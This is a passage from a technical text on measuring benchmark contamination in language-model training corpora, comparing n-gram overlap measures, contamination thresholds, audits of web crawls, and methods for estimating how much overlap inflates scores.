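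Benchmark questions are also much shorter than the passages in this test. When Olsen and colleagues halved the minimum length of the shared passage to about a quarter of a page, the AUC for chains fell to between 0.969 and 0.987. To find 99% of the positives, they had to accept nearly all the negatives too. A 50-word question is about 275 characters long, roughly half the length of those shorter passages, and has about 13 fingerprints. A contamination check could keep all the 5-grams of such short texts instead of winnowing them.

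### Scoring unbroken stretches

A simpler way to use position is to look for long runs of matching tokens. *Llama 2* (2023) counts a token as contaminated if it lies in a run of more than 10 tokens that occurs in both the item and the training text. Up to four tokens in the run may differ, to allow for small variations in how the item is written. The first 10 tokens have to match exactly, and the run can't end on a mismatch. If it could, every match could grow by up to four tokens that aren't in the training text.

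Suppose a web page copies a 50-token item but replaces tokens 20, 25, 30 and 35. Without the allowance, only tokens 1 to 19 and 36 to 50 are in long enough runs, so token coverage is 34/50, or 0.68. With the allowance, the first 19 tokens start a run that continues across all four replacements to the end of the item. But if the replaced tokens are 10, 20, 30 and 40, no unbroken stretch is longer than ten tokens, so no run can start and coverage is 0 with or without the allowance.

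Tolerating mismatches also makes accidental matches longer. If a stock phrase of 11 tokens occurs on a million pages, each page is another chance for the text to match the item again a word or two later. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 used a similar method with 8-token n-grams, a length that makes it easier for such a phrase to start a run.

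To avoid adding up scattered phrases, the longest-span measure from Singh and colleagues counts only the longest match, as a share of the item's length. It, too, can allow skipped tokens. The table compares the measures for a 50-word item with n = 8, using words as tokens. In the last column, skipped words count as part of the match.

| What the corpus contains | Containment | Token coverage | Longest span | Longest span, four skips allowed |
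|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item with one word in the middle changed | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The item with words 10, 20, 30 and 40 changed | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1 |
| The first half of the item | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four ten-word phrases from the item, on different pages | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second row is a copy that any reader would recognize, and the last row is probably chance. Containment is slightly higher for the chance matches than for the copy. Coverage is higher for the copy, but it is 0.80 for the chance matches, which is more than for a copy of half the item. The longest span doesn't separate the two at all without skips, but it separates them clearly when skips are allowed.

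In Singh and colleagues' experiments, however, the longest-span measure worked best with no skips allowed. Copies with several evenly spaced changes may have been rare in the corpora they searched, or may have done little to raise the models' scores. FindMyText lets the offset drift a little, so it can also follow a copy past an inserted word, which a skip allowance can't do.

Even a long unbroken match doesn't prove that the training text came from the benchmark. The 61 words of wedding advice would give a 100-word validation text a longest span of at least 0.61, although both copies came from the same boilerplate. The Wikipedia texts in the Basque version of QNLI are a similar case. Decon, as documented in *Olmo 3*, is therefore meant to distinguish text derived from a benchmark item from noise and from the item's own sources. Requiring the answer to appear near the question helps, because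 an encyclopedia article may contain the answer but rarely has the question next to it.

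## Setting and checking a threshold

Containment, token coverage and the longest span all give an item a score between 0 and 1. To count the contaminated items or decide what to discard, developers set a contamination threshold, or cut-off, and count an item as contaminated if its score reaches it. Published cut-offs range from a single matching n-gram to 85% of the item. For some benchmarks, the choice of cut-off changes the contamination rate from zero to a third.

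### What a score of 0.8 means

A containment of 0.8 means that 80% of the item's distinct n-grams occur in the corpus, but the share of its words that occur there can be different. For example, a 50-word item with 38 distinct 13-grams has a containment of 0.82 if a web page copies only its first 43 words, or 86% of them, because 31 of the 13-grams match. Containment is also 0.82 if the page copies the whole item but replaces the seventh word, although the page then has 98% of the item's words.

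The probability that an item scoring 0.8 or higher is contaminated is not necessarily 80%. It depends on how many copied and uncopied items reach that score, which varies between benchmarks. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, a language model judged only 1% to 3% of the items at or above 0.8 to be superficial matches. But in a benchmark built on Wikipedia passages, most items could score close to 1 even if the corpus contained none of the questions.

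Choosing a cut-off means deciding how much matching text is enough to flag an item. A higher cut-off flags fewer false matches but misses more copies. A single value can keep both errors rare only if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1.

### Cut-offs in use

The best-known rule comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues called an item dirty if it shared even one n-gram with any training document. They counted in words and chose n separately for each benchmark so that 95% of its items were at least n words long. For ordinary language tasks, they kept n between 8 and 13. Later papers don't always describe this rule correctly. Singh and colleagues, for example, correctly describe it as a single match in one place but as a share of tokens in another.

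*Llama 2* calls the single-match rule deliberately conservative because it was meant to leave a clean set that people could trust. The rule can't show how much of an item occurs in the corpus. In 2022, the PaLM team at Google instead required at least 70% of an item's 8-grams to match, as both *Llama 2* and Jiang and colleagues report.

The Llama 2 team measured token coverage and used two cut-offs, labelling items below 20% "clean" and items at 80% or more "dirty". The team also tried minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, because short matches from different documents can add up to a high score. The minimum length is in effect another threshold, and it can miss copies of short items. With a minimum of 50 tokens, an item of 45 tokens scores 0 even if the corpus has an exact copy.

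| Rule | Unit and n | What the score measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | words, n = 8 to 13 | any match | one n-gram |
| PaLM, 2022 | n = 8 | share of n-grams | 70% |
| Llama 2, 2023 | model tokens, runs longer than 10 | share of tokens | clean below 20%, dirty from 80% |
| Infini-gram mini, 2025 | 50 characters, starting at each word | share of strings | clean below 20%, dirty from 80% |
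| Decon, default settings | model tokens, n = 5 | rarity-weighted score | 0.8 |
| K2-Horizon, 2026 | model tokens, n = 8 for questions | rarity-weighted score | 0.85 |

The same percentage is stricter in some rows than in others. For Infini-gram mini, Xu and colleagues took their bands from Llama 2 but applied them to a different measure. Suppose a question has 50 words of five letters each. It has 42 strings of 50 characters that start at a word. Replacing one word in the middle breaks nine of them and leaves 33/42, or 0.79, so the altered copy does not count as dirty. Llama 2's rule allows the replacement, so the same copy scores 1. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, a question needs at least 53 such words for a copy with one word changed in the middle to count as dirty. For shorter questions, their dirty rate mostly counts verbatim copies.

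In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues reused the 20% and 80% bands for DCLM-baseline, this time with 10-grams. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* still used the single-match rule, also with 10-grams, and over 80% of the flagged matches involved just three benchmarks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) sets a separate cut-off for each benchmark based on how much the flagged items seem to raise the model's score.

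### How length changes the meaning of a cut-off

An item of 14 words has two 13-grams, so its containment can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and any cut-off above 0.5 requires an exact copy. Longer items can have many more values, and a page can reach a given cut-off by copying a smaller share of their words. The table shows how many consecutive words a page has to copy to reach the cut-off at n = 13. The last column gives the containment if the page copies the whole item but changes one word in the middle.

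| Item length in words | 13-grams | Copied words needed for 0.2 | Copied words needed for 0.8 | Containment with one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 13 (93%) | 14 (100%) | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 (70%) | 19 (95%) | 0 |
| 50 | 38 | 20 (40%) | 43 (86%) | 0.66 |
| 200 | 188 | 50 (25%) | 163 (82%) | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 988 | 210 (21%) | 803 (80%) | 0.99 |

At a cut-off of 0.8, one changed word can hide a copy of a 50-word question but not of a 200-word passage. A cut-off of 0.2 can wrongly flag a long passage because it contains a common quotation. The preamble to the United States Constitution has 52 words and therefore 40 13-grams, so a 200-word passage that quotes it in full scores at least 40/188, or 0.21, even if the other 148 words are new.

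The single-match rule depends on length even more. One matching 13-gram is half of all the 13-grams in a 14-word item, but only about half a percent of those in a 200-word passage. The rule will therefore nearly always make a benchmark of long passages look more contaminated than a benchmark of short questions.

Setting a separate n for each benchmark, as was done for GPT-3, reduces the problem between benchmarks but not within each one. Decon, the matching tool behind the last two rules in the first table, addresses it within a benchmark by requiring a closer match for short items. Reporting results separately for short, medium and long items is another simple precaution, because a cut-off that works for one group may fail for another.

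### What the Infini-gram mini audit found

Xu and colleagues applied their 80% cut-off to the test sets of 24 benchmarks and found non-trivial contamination in 12. They have since extended the audit to newer crawls in a public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which covers two older corpora and six monthly crawls from the first half of 2025. For ten of the benchmarks, the table gives the percentage of dirty items in the older corpora and the lowest and highest percentages among the six crawls.

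| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Lowest 2025 crawl | Highest 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 (February) | 13.5 (January) |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1 (March) | 11.9 (January) |
| OpenbookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 (June) | 30.2 (February) |
| SQuAD (passages) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 (April) | 33.0 (February) |
| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 0.7 (April) | 2.7 (June) |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 (February) | 40.0 (April and May) |
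| GSM8K | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 (April) | 74.2 (May) |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 (January) | 8.2 (June) |
| HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 0 (three crawls) | 0.6 (three crawls) |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 0 | 0 (five crawls) | 0.1 (June) |

The MMLU figure is fairly stable from month to month, which suggests that copies of its questions are spread over many sites. The GSM8K figure goes from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May and back to 7.3% in June, likely because the May crawl picked up one or a few pages containing most of the test set. This also happened on a smaller scale in January, when most of the GSM8K matches came from a single derived dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face. A developer therefore has to check the crawls used for training, since a figure from the previous month may be off by a factor of a hundred.

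Some of the rates are also less exact than they look. For GSM8K in the January crawl, Xu and colleagues report 5.5% in their main results but 76 of 1,000 items (7.6%) in their detailed counts, and the bulletin gives 5.0%. Random sampling probably doesn't fully explain these differences. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so any two samples of 1,000 share at least 681 and should give closer results.

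The language model that checked the dirty items for answers saw only a short excerpt for each one: the 50-character string that was rarest in the corpus, with 400 characters of text on either side. Its full results, as percentages of the dirty items, were:

| What the corpus contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58 |
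| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question without the answer | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Superficial match | 3.1 | 1 | 3 |

The January crawl has more questions without answers partly because the solutions in the derived GSM8K dataset contain deliberate errors, added to test whether models could find them.

The 82.6% for DCLM-baseline probably overestimates how often a question appeared with its answer. More than a quarter of the dirty items there came from SQuAD and CoQA, for which Xu and colleagues searched for the passage rather than the question. The other benchmarks supplied less than 75%, so the model must have put some SQuAD or CoQA passages in the top category. This is unsurprising, because every SQuAD answer is a phrase from the passage. However, the model received only one short excerpt per item, so it would have missed answers at the bottom of a page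 or in another copy.

### How far the rate moves with the cut-off

The bulletin gives only the dirty rate, but Xu and colleagues also counted "suspicious" items, which score from 20% up to 80%. Adding these to the dirty items shows what the rate would have been at a cut-off of 20%. The results for DCLM-baseline are:

| Benchmark | Rate at a cut-off of 80% | Rate at a cut-off of 20% |
|---|---|---|
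| SQuAD | 40.1% | 41.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| MMLU | 27.7% | 41.9% |
| CoQA | 18.4% | 56.0% |
| AGIEval | 3.1% | 18.6% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 34.1% |

For SQuAD and ARC-Challenge, moving the cut-off between 20% and 80% makes almost no difference, because nearly every item is either almost absent from the corpus or almost entirely present. For HellaSwag, a developer could truthfully report a rate of 0% or 34%, depending on the cut-off. HellaSwag asks which ending fits a short description, and many of the descriptions come from how-to articles, so the partial matches may be pieces of those articles. In the January crawl, LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, had no dirty items and 188 suspicious ones out of 880. Contest problems describe their input in similar stock phrases, which could account for most of the suspicious items.

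Other teams' results also vary greatly with the threshold, so publishing a figure for only one threshold would badly mislead readers about how certain it is. In the Llama 2 training data, 26% of HellaSwag items had a coverage of at least 20%, and 8% had a coverage of at least 80%. For MMLU, the figures were 16% and 11%. Jiang and colleagues applied a similar rule to 11,490 news articles from a summarization benchmark, and 94% of the articles counted as contaminated at a threshold of 75%, but only 20% did at 85%.

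The scores of the flagged items sometimes suggest that the exact cut-off isn't critical. The K2 Team found 197,149 matches at a cut-off of 0.85 and removed the documents containing them. *K2-Horizon* reports that about 172,000 of these matches scored 0.95 or higher, so raising the cut-off to 0.95 would have lost only about 13% of them. The count leaves out everything below 0.85, so we can't tell how many matches a lower cut-off would have added.

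### Checking a cut-off by reading matches

A count of flagged items doesn't show how many are real copies, so someone has to read the matches. Brown and colleagues did this for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, after the single-match rule marked 8,898 of its 9,536 items (93%) as dirty. Every matching training document contained only the source passage and none of the questions or answers, so the rule was wrong for that benchmark even though it had worked as designed.

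*Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) tests search over program code for a business software platform. It checks for overlap using 13-grams and compares texts shorter than 13 tokens whole. On one part of the benchmark, 22.83% of the items were dirty: 14.15% matched in the code alone, 6.60% in the question alone, and 2.08% in both. All 46 matching questions had at most 12 words and were generic titles such as "Copy an array". None of the code samples was an exact copy. Most of the dirty items therefore seem to have matched on stock titles and boilerplate code.

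A reasonable procedure for a new benchmark is as follows.

1. Plot the scores of all the items. If there are two clear groups with little in between, put the cut-off in the gap. If there is no gap, expect the result to depend on the cut-off.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a copy, for example the same question with at most small changes in wording, and whether the answer has to be there.
3. Draw a random sample of items from each band of scores, including bands below the cut-off, and read the matching text in the corpus.
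4. For each band, multiply the share of copies in the sample by the number of items in the band.
5. Use these estimates to work out the precision (the share of flagged items that are copies) and the share of all copies that the cut-off catches.

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items and the readers find the following:

| Containment | Items | Items read | Copies among those read | Estimated copies in the band |
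|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,600 | 100 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.2 up to 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 up to 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 180 | 60 | 57 | 171 |

That makes an estimated 269 copies, or 13.5% of the benchmark. The possible cut-offs compare as follows.

| Cut-off | Items flagged | Contamination rate | Precision | Share of copies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 180 | 9% | 95% | 64% |
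| 0.5 | 240 | 12% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 20% | 63% | 94% |

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly every flagged item is a copy, but the check misses about a third of the copies. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 leaves far fewer copies in the clean set, but over a third of the flagged items are not copies. In this example, 0.5 gives the contamination rate closest to the estimated 13.5%, because its 27 false matches offset about half of the 56 copies it misses.

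Checking more items is most useful in the lowest band, even though copies are rarest there. The readers found one copy in 100 items, so the true share could be anywhere from nearly 0 to about 5.4%. At 5.4%, 87 of the band's 1,600 items would be copies, and a threshold of 0.8 could catch as few as 50% of all copies. If the readers had checked 300 items in that band and found no copies, the true share would probably be below 1%, or 16 items.

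Reading this band also takes more work. The program has found little or nothing to show, so readers have to search the corpus themselves, for example by looking for an unusual name or number from the question. They will still miss copies that share no distinctive words with the original.

Software can speed up checking the other bands. Decon's documentation, from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a command that displays individual matches, filtered by benchmark and minimum score, and another that compares two runs with different settings. It recommends trying different settings on one's own data. A language model can sort many more matches than people can, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues, but someone should check a sample of its decisions by hand. The SQuAD passages show how it can misjudge matches.

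### Planting copies

One can measure missed copies directly by putting known copies into the text and checking whether the program finds them. The copies should go into a test version of the corpus, so that no model trains on them. Newly written questions in the benchmark's format are best, because the real questions may already be in the corpus.

Each question should appear in several versions, such as an exact copy, copies with a few words replaced, a copy with different option labels, and a copy in the middle of a long page. Detection rates for simple cases can be calculated beforehand. The next table shows how often a cut-off catches a 50-word question if the changed words are at random positions and nothing else in the corpus matches.

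| Version of the question | n = 8, cut-off 0.5 | n = 8, cut-off 0.8 | n = 13, cut-off 0.5 | n = 13, cut-off 0.8 | Any 13-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One word changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Two words changed | 100% | 7% | 65% | 5% | 100% |

At n = 13 and a cut-off of 0.8, the check catches a copy only if at most seven of its 38 n-grams are lost. A copy with one changed word is therefore caught only if that word is among the first or last seven. With n = 8, the check always catches a copy with one changed word but almost never one with two. Real edits often fall close together, so these figures probably understate how often the check catches real copies. The edits that readers found in step 3 are a better model for planted copies than random edits are.

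Planted copies also reveal programming errors, which no calculation can do. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark text before training GPT-3, but a bug made their filter fail on long documents such as books. They discovered this only through the later overlap analysis, when retraining the model would have cost too much, and had to leave several benchmarks out of the paper. A test question planted in the middle of a book would presumably have exposed the bug.

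A result of zero is another reason to test the program. Liu and colleagues applied the same filter to RedPajama as to the Pile. It removed 53,195 of the 365 million documents in RedPajama's C4 portion but none of the 476 million in the portion labeled Common Crawl, although C4 also comes from Common Crawl. The two portions were processed differently, which may explain the difference, but a program that had failed to read the files would also have removed nothing.

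### Publishing more than one rate

Once a check works, publishing its results at several cut-offs takes little extra work. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* repeated its scans with different rules, including those of GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2. It attributes the higher rates for BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU to overlap with encyclopedic passages rather than to leaked answers.

*WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems about wireless communication, tests several values of n. A problem counts as clean if none of its n-grams occur in a large collection of scientific papers. At n = 8, only 33.0% of the test problems are clean, while at n = 15, 98.8% are. The developers used n = 13, which they describe as a working choice, not a proven optimum. They fixed it before comparing any model's results on the clean problems with those on the full benchmark, so they could not have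 chosen it to make the scores look best. They also published which problems are clean at each n they tested, so readers can use a different value without searching the papers again.

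## Estimating how much the overlap raised a score

A developer who finds 200 of a benchmark's items in a corpus still has to estimate how many points they added to the model's score. The usual measure is the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the full benchmark minus its score on the items that the overlap check did not flag. Brown and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-3, and Singh and colleagues later named the measure. It is easy to calculate because it needs only the model's results and a list of the flagged items. But it can be wrong by several points in either direction, and experiments that control what a model trains on give better evidence.

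### Full score minus clean score

Suppose an overlap check flags 200 of 1,000 items. The model gets 90% of the flagged items right and 70% of the other 800. That makes 180 + 560 = 740 correct answers, or 74%, so the estimated performance gain is 74 − 70 = 4 points. If f is the share of items flagged, the same result follows from

estimated performance gain = f × (score on flagged items − score on clean items)

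which here is 0.2 × 20. A large difference on a handful of items therefore hardly affects the benchmark score. With only two items flagged, the same 20-point difference would add 0.04 points.

Part of any gain may be due to chance. Singh and colleagues divide the gain by a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is 0.44 and N is 800, which gives a standard error of 1.55 points. The 4-point gain is 2.6 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same percentages on a benchmark of 100 items, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and a 4-point gain could easily be due to chance.

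This formula overstates the standard error when few items are flagged, because the clean items then make up most of the full benchmark and the two scores can't differ much by chance. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √f, which lowers it from 1.55 to 0.69 points in the example. The correction becomes negligible when nearly every item is flagged, and the estimate is then very noisy. With 25 clean items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 10 points.

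Copies that the check misses make the estimated gain too small, because they raise the score on the supposedly clean items. If the check in the example had found only 100 of the 200 copied items, the "clean" score would have been 650 out of 900, or 72.2%, and the estimated gain would have dropped from 4 points to 1.8.

### When the flagged items are easier anyway

The calculation assumes that, without the copies, the model would have done equally well on the flagged and the clean items. To see what happens if this is false, compare it with a similar model that never saw the flagged items:

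| Model | 200 flagged items | 800 clean items | All items | Full minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the flagged items | 90% | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| Never saw them | 82% | 70% | 72.4% | 2.4 points |

The copies can't have helped the second model, so its 2.4-point "gain" comes from the flagged items being easier. The copies account for only the remaining 1.6 points of the first model's gain.

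The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the flagged items are hard, and a model trained without the copies would get only 50% of them right. If the copies raise this to 70%, the same as on the clean items, the estimated gain is zero, although the copies added 4 points to the benchmark score.

Questions that overlap with the corpus are likely to differ in difficulty from the rest, even if the model never saw them. A question about a famous event is more likely to share phrases with the web than one about an obscure event, and a model is more likely to know the answer. A long word problem, however, has more phrases that can match by chance, and it often takes more steps to solve.

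Earlier model reports suggest that the difference can be large. Singh and colleagues list approximate gains from these reports, some as low as −9.8 points for GPT-3 and −10.6 points for FLAN, a Google model from 2021. Training on an item should rarely make a model much worse at it, so these negative values probably arose because the flagged items were harder or the clean sets were very small. The same causes could just as easily produce a false gain of 10 points.

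The best remedy, listed in the table, is to test a model of similar ability that never trained on the flagged items and subtract its difference. Such a model is rarely available. A much weaker model is a poor substitute because it may get nearly everything wrong and so score the same on easy and hard items.

### Choosing a measure by its effect on scores

The estimated gain also depends on the overlap measure and the threshold, which developers used to set in advance. In 2024, Singh and colleagues proposed choosing them based on their results, assuming that a good measure flags the items on which a model has an advantage. They called this the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM).

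1. Score every benchmark item with several overlap measures. They used containment, token coverage, token coverage with a few mismatches allowed, and the longest matching span.
2. Move the threshold from 0 to 1. At each value, split the benchmark into flagged and clean items and compute the estimated performance gain.
3. Divide each gain by its standard error, and choose the threshold with the highest result for each combination of model and benchmark.
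4. Plot the gain against the percentage of items flagged, with one curve for each measure.

Step 4 makes the measures comparable because 20% of the benchmark is the same number of items under either measure, whereas a threshold of 0.5 is much stricter for the longest span than for token coverage. The measure whose curve rises faster is better at ranking the items with an advantage first.

Some curves rise and then fall as a lower threshold flags more items. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall to false matches, such as "a mosaic with chips of" in a mathematics problem. But false matches on items of average difficulty would leave the curve flat, because removing those items from the clean set doesn't change its average score. The curve falls only if the newly flagged items are harder than the remaining clean ones. The falling curves therefore suggest that overlap and difficulty are related.

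The study covered 13 benchmarks and seven models, all of them now old. Four were the first Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three were Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant gain under each measure, using 8-token n-grams. The last column gives the threshold chosen for the largest Llama model with whichever measure worked best.

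| Benchmark | Containment | Token coverage | Longest span | Chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.05 |
| HumanEval | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.10 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.24 |
| MMLU | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.08 |
| PIQA | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.13 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0.18 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.22 |
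| Natural Questions (search queries) | 2 | 2 | 1 | none |

The other three benchmarks showed no significant gain on any measure. Two of them, COPA and SIQA, test common sense, and up to about half of their items had some overlap. The third, a set of programming contest problems, had no overlap.

For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, 18 points on HumanEval, and at least 10 points on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models mostly gained between 2 and 8 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier reports underestimated the effect of contamination, mainly because their checks missed too many affected items. On PIQA, for example, the largest Llama model's estimated gain never exceeded about 4 points when the check used n-grams of 10 or more tokens. Checks that ignored n-grams occurring only once in the corpus also missed items on which models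 had an advantage.

The chosen thresholds are far below the 0.7 or 0.8 that other developers used. At a threshold of 0.08, a single matching run of 8 tokens flags any MMLU item shorter than 100 tokens. A run that short will rarely include the answer. The model may have seen the rest of the question in slightly different words, or the flagged questions may just be easier.

One GSM8K problem shows how hard it is to tell whether overlap raised a score. The task is to find how many wheels are left over after assembling 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the corpus is "cars and 73 motorcycles", preceded by a different number of cars, and only 11.5% of the problem matches. Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved it. The corpus may well contain a variant of this problem, but larger models also solve more problems in general.

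The gain of 25 points on Big Bench Hard probably has more than one cause too. Since the gain is f times the difference in scores, the flagged items must have scored more than 25 points above the clean ones. Big Bench Hard combines very different tasks, and if the corpus overlapped more with the easier ones, that alone could produce a large gain.

Choosing the most significant result also tends to exaggerate the estimated gain. When there is no real effect, twenty independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive 64% of the time. Neighboring thresholds flag mostly the same items, so the risk is lower here, but it increases with every additional measure and setting. A simple precaution would be to choose the threshold on one half of the items and estimate the gain on the other half.

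Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and that searching through enough measures could turn up one that favors easy items. They recommend publishing the share of flagged items and the chosen threshold along with the gain. They also found that the best threshold varied much less between models on one benchmark (a standard deviation of 0.02) than between benchmarks (0.1), which makes it less likely that the thresholds are just noise.

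The gain from contamination increased with the size of the Llama model on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MMLU, but the smaller models gained more on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA. The large models already did well on those last four benchmarks, so contamination could not raise their scores as much. A model that gets 95% of the clean items right can't gain more than 5 points from contamination, even if it has memorized every contaminated item.

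### Llama 3 and later applications

Meta's Llama 3 team also used this method in 2024, with 8-gram token coverage. On SQuAD and MATH, low thresholds flagged many items, but the estimated gain was zero. The team could not estimate the gain for HumanEval, MBPP, MMLU, or MMLU's harder version, MMLU-Pro, because even higher thresholds flagged so many items that too few clean ones remained for comparison.

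The result for MATH is weak evidence that the copies were harmless. Singh and colleagues found no significant gain on MATH for any model when they measured overlap by token coverage, but they found one for three of the seven models when they used the longest span. The SQuAD result has a simpler explanation, which is that a model gets the passage along with the question and so may gain little from having read the passage before.

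Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, applied the method to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens and measured 8-gram coverage on five benchmarks. They found practically no gain from contamination on any of them.

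One of the benchmarks, HANS, had almost no overlap. Three others had a lot of overlap at low thresholds, probably because the first sentences of their items came from public texts, which don't reveal the answers. On the fifth, ANLI, nearly every item shared at least one 8-gram with the corpus. The estimated gain jumped at the lowest threshold, but Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the tiny clean set because the estimate moved so erratically. The smaller model did no better than guessing on three of the benchmarks, so its results there are of little use for estimating the gain.

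*WirelessMathBench-XL* compared full and clean scores in 2025. In 2026, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* used clean items to compare two training sets, one of randomly chosen web documents and the other of documents with word frequencies similar to those of seven benchmarks. Models with 3.33 billion parameters scored 3.11 points higher on average with the second set. When the 161 flagged items out of 36,934 were excluded, the difference was 3.16 points.

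This is a better use of clean items than estimating a gain, because both models answer the same questions, so their difficulty largely cancels out. But the check may have missed many copies. It flagged two ARC-Challenge questions, while Xu and colleagues had found about a third of that benchmark's questions in DCLM-baseline, a corpus from the same project. This may be because the check covered only a sample of the documents, as the paper's survey of contamination rates did.

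### Planting test items in the training data

In controlled experiments, researchers choose which items a model is trained on, which avoids the problem of item difficulty. The method that takes the least compute is to train a finished model a little further on benchmark text. Singh and colleagues cite two such tests by Google. Training on web pages with HellaSwag extracts raised the HellaSwag scores of two Gemini models by about 4.9 and 8.2 points, and training on reformatted HumanEval problems raised the HumanEval score of a later Gemini model by about 14.6 points. These figures probably overstate the effect of the same text scattered through pretraining, because the models were trained on it last.

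Jiang and colleagues planted their copies during pretraining. They compared copies with and without answers, and also varied the number of copies from 0 to 20 in a corpus of 3.3 billion tokens. On three of the four benchmarks, scores rose at first but began to fall at around 10 copies, and at 20 copies some were below those of the clean model. On the fourth benchmark, which tests summarization, the overlap between the model's summaries and the reference summaries kept rising, but a broader quality score rose and fell like the others. This pattern does not hold for every dataset and corpus, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that the turning point depends on the size of the model and the corpus.

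They also trained a larger, 774-million-parameter model on 19.8 billion tokens. Including sixty copies of the items with their answers in the training data raised its main word-overlap score for summaries from 27.5 to 28.4, and its MMLU score from 22.9% to 23.9%. The MMLU increase means little, since both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

In another experiment, they tested the estimated performance gain itself. They trained one model on the original corpus and another on the same corpus plus every SQuAD item with its answer. Then they split the items by token coverage, in the style of Llama 2, and scored both models on each part. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

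| Items, by token coverage | Number of items | Original model | Contaminated model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 571 | 9.09 | 9.92 | 0.83 |
| 70% or more | 9,999 | 9.61 | 11.39 | 1.78 |
| Below 90% | 9,741 | 9.59 | 11.37 | 1.78 |
| 90% or more | 856 | 9.24 | 10.21 | 0.97 |

On all the items, the original model scores about 9.6 and the contaminated one about 11.3, so the copies added roughly 1.7 points. But if we treat the items below 90% as clean, the contaminated model's estimated gain is 11.3 − 11.4, or about −0.1. A developer who saw only this figure would conclude that contamination had no effect.

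The coverage figures are the same for both models, so Jiang and colleagues apparently measured overlap with the original corpus, without the planted copies. A check of the full corpus would have flagged every item and left no clean set. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a check misses copies that affect flagged and unflagged items alike, not that overlap measures fail to find exact copies.

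In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the ordinary text and one on text with planted passages, including items from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, PopQA (factual questions) and WinoGrande (fill-in-the-blank sentences). For most of the datasets, they randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the corpus. They first removed 7,540 documents that already matched the planted texts, so that these counts would be accurate.

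The items with no copies are a fair comparison group because random assignment should make them as difficult on average as those with 16 or 64 copies. The planted texts, which also included book passages and biographies, made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, far below the roughly 3% of repeated text at which an earlier study found that models get worse in general.

A single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA in models trained on 100 billion tokens. More copies generally led to stronger memorization, but the effect grew more slowly in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. Memorization thus seems to depend on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus and on the model's size.

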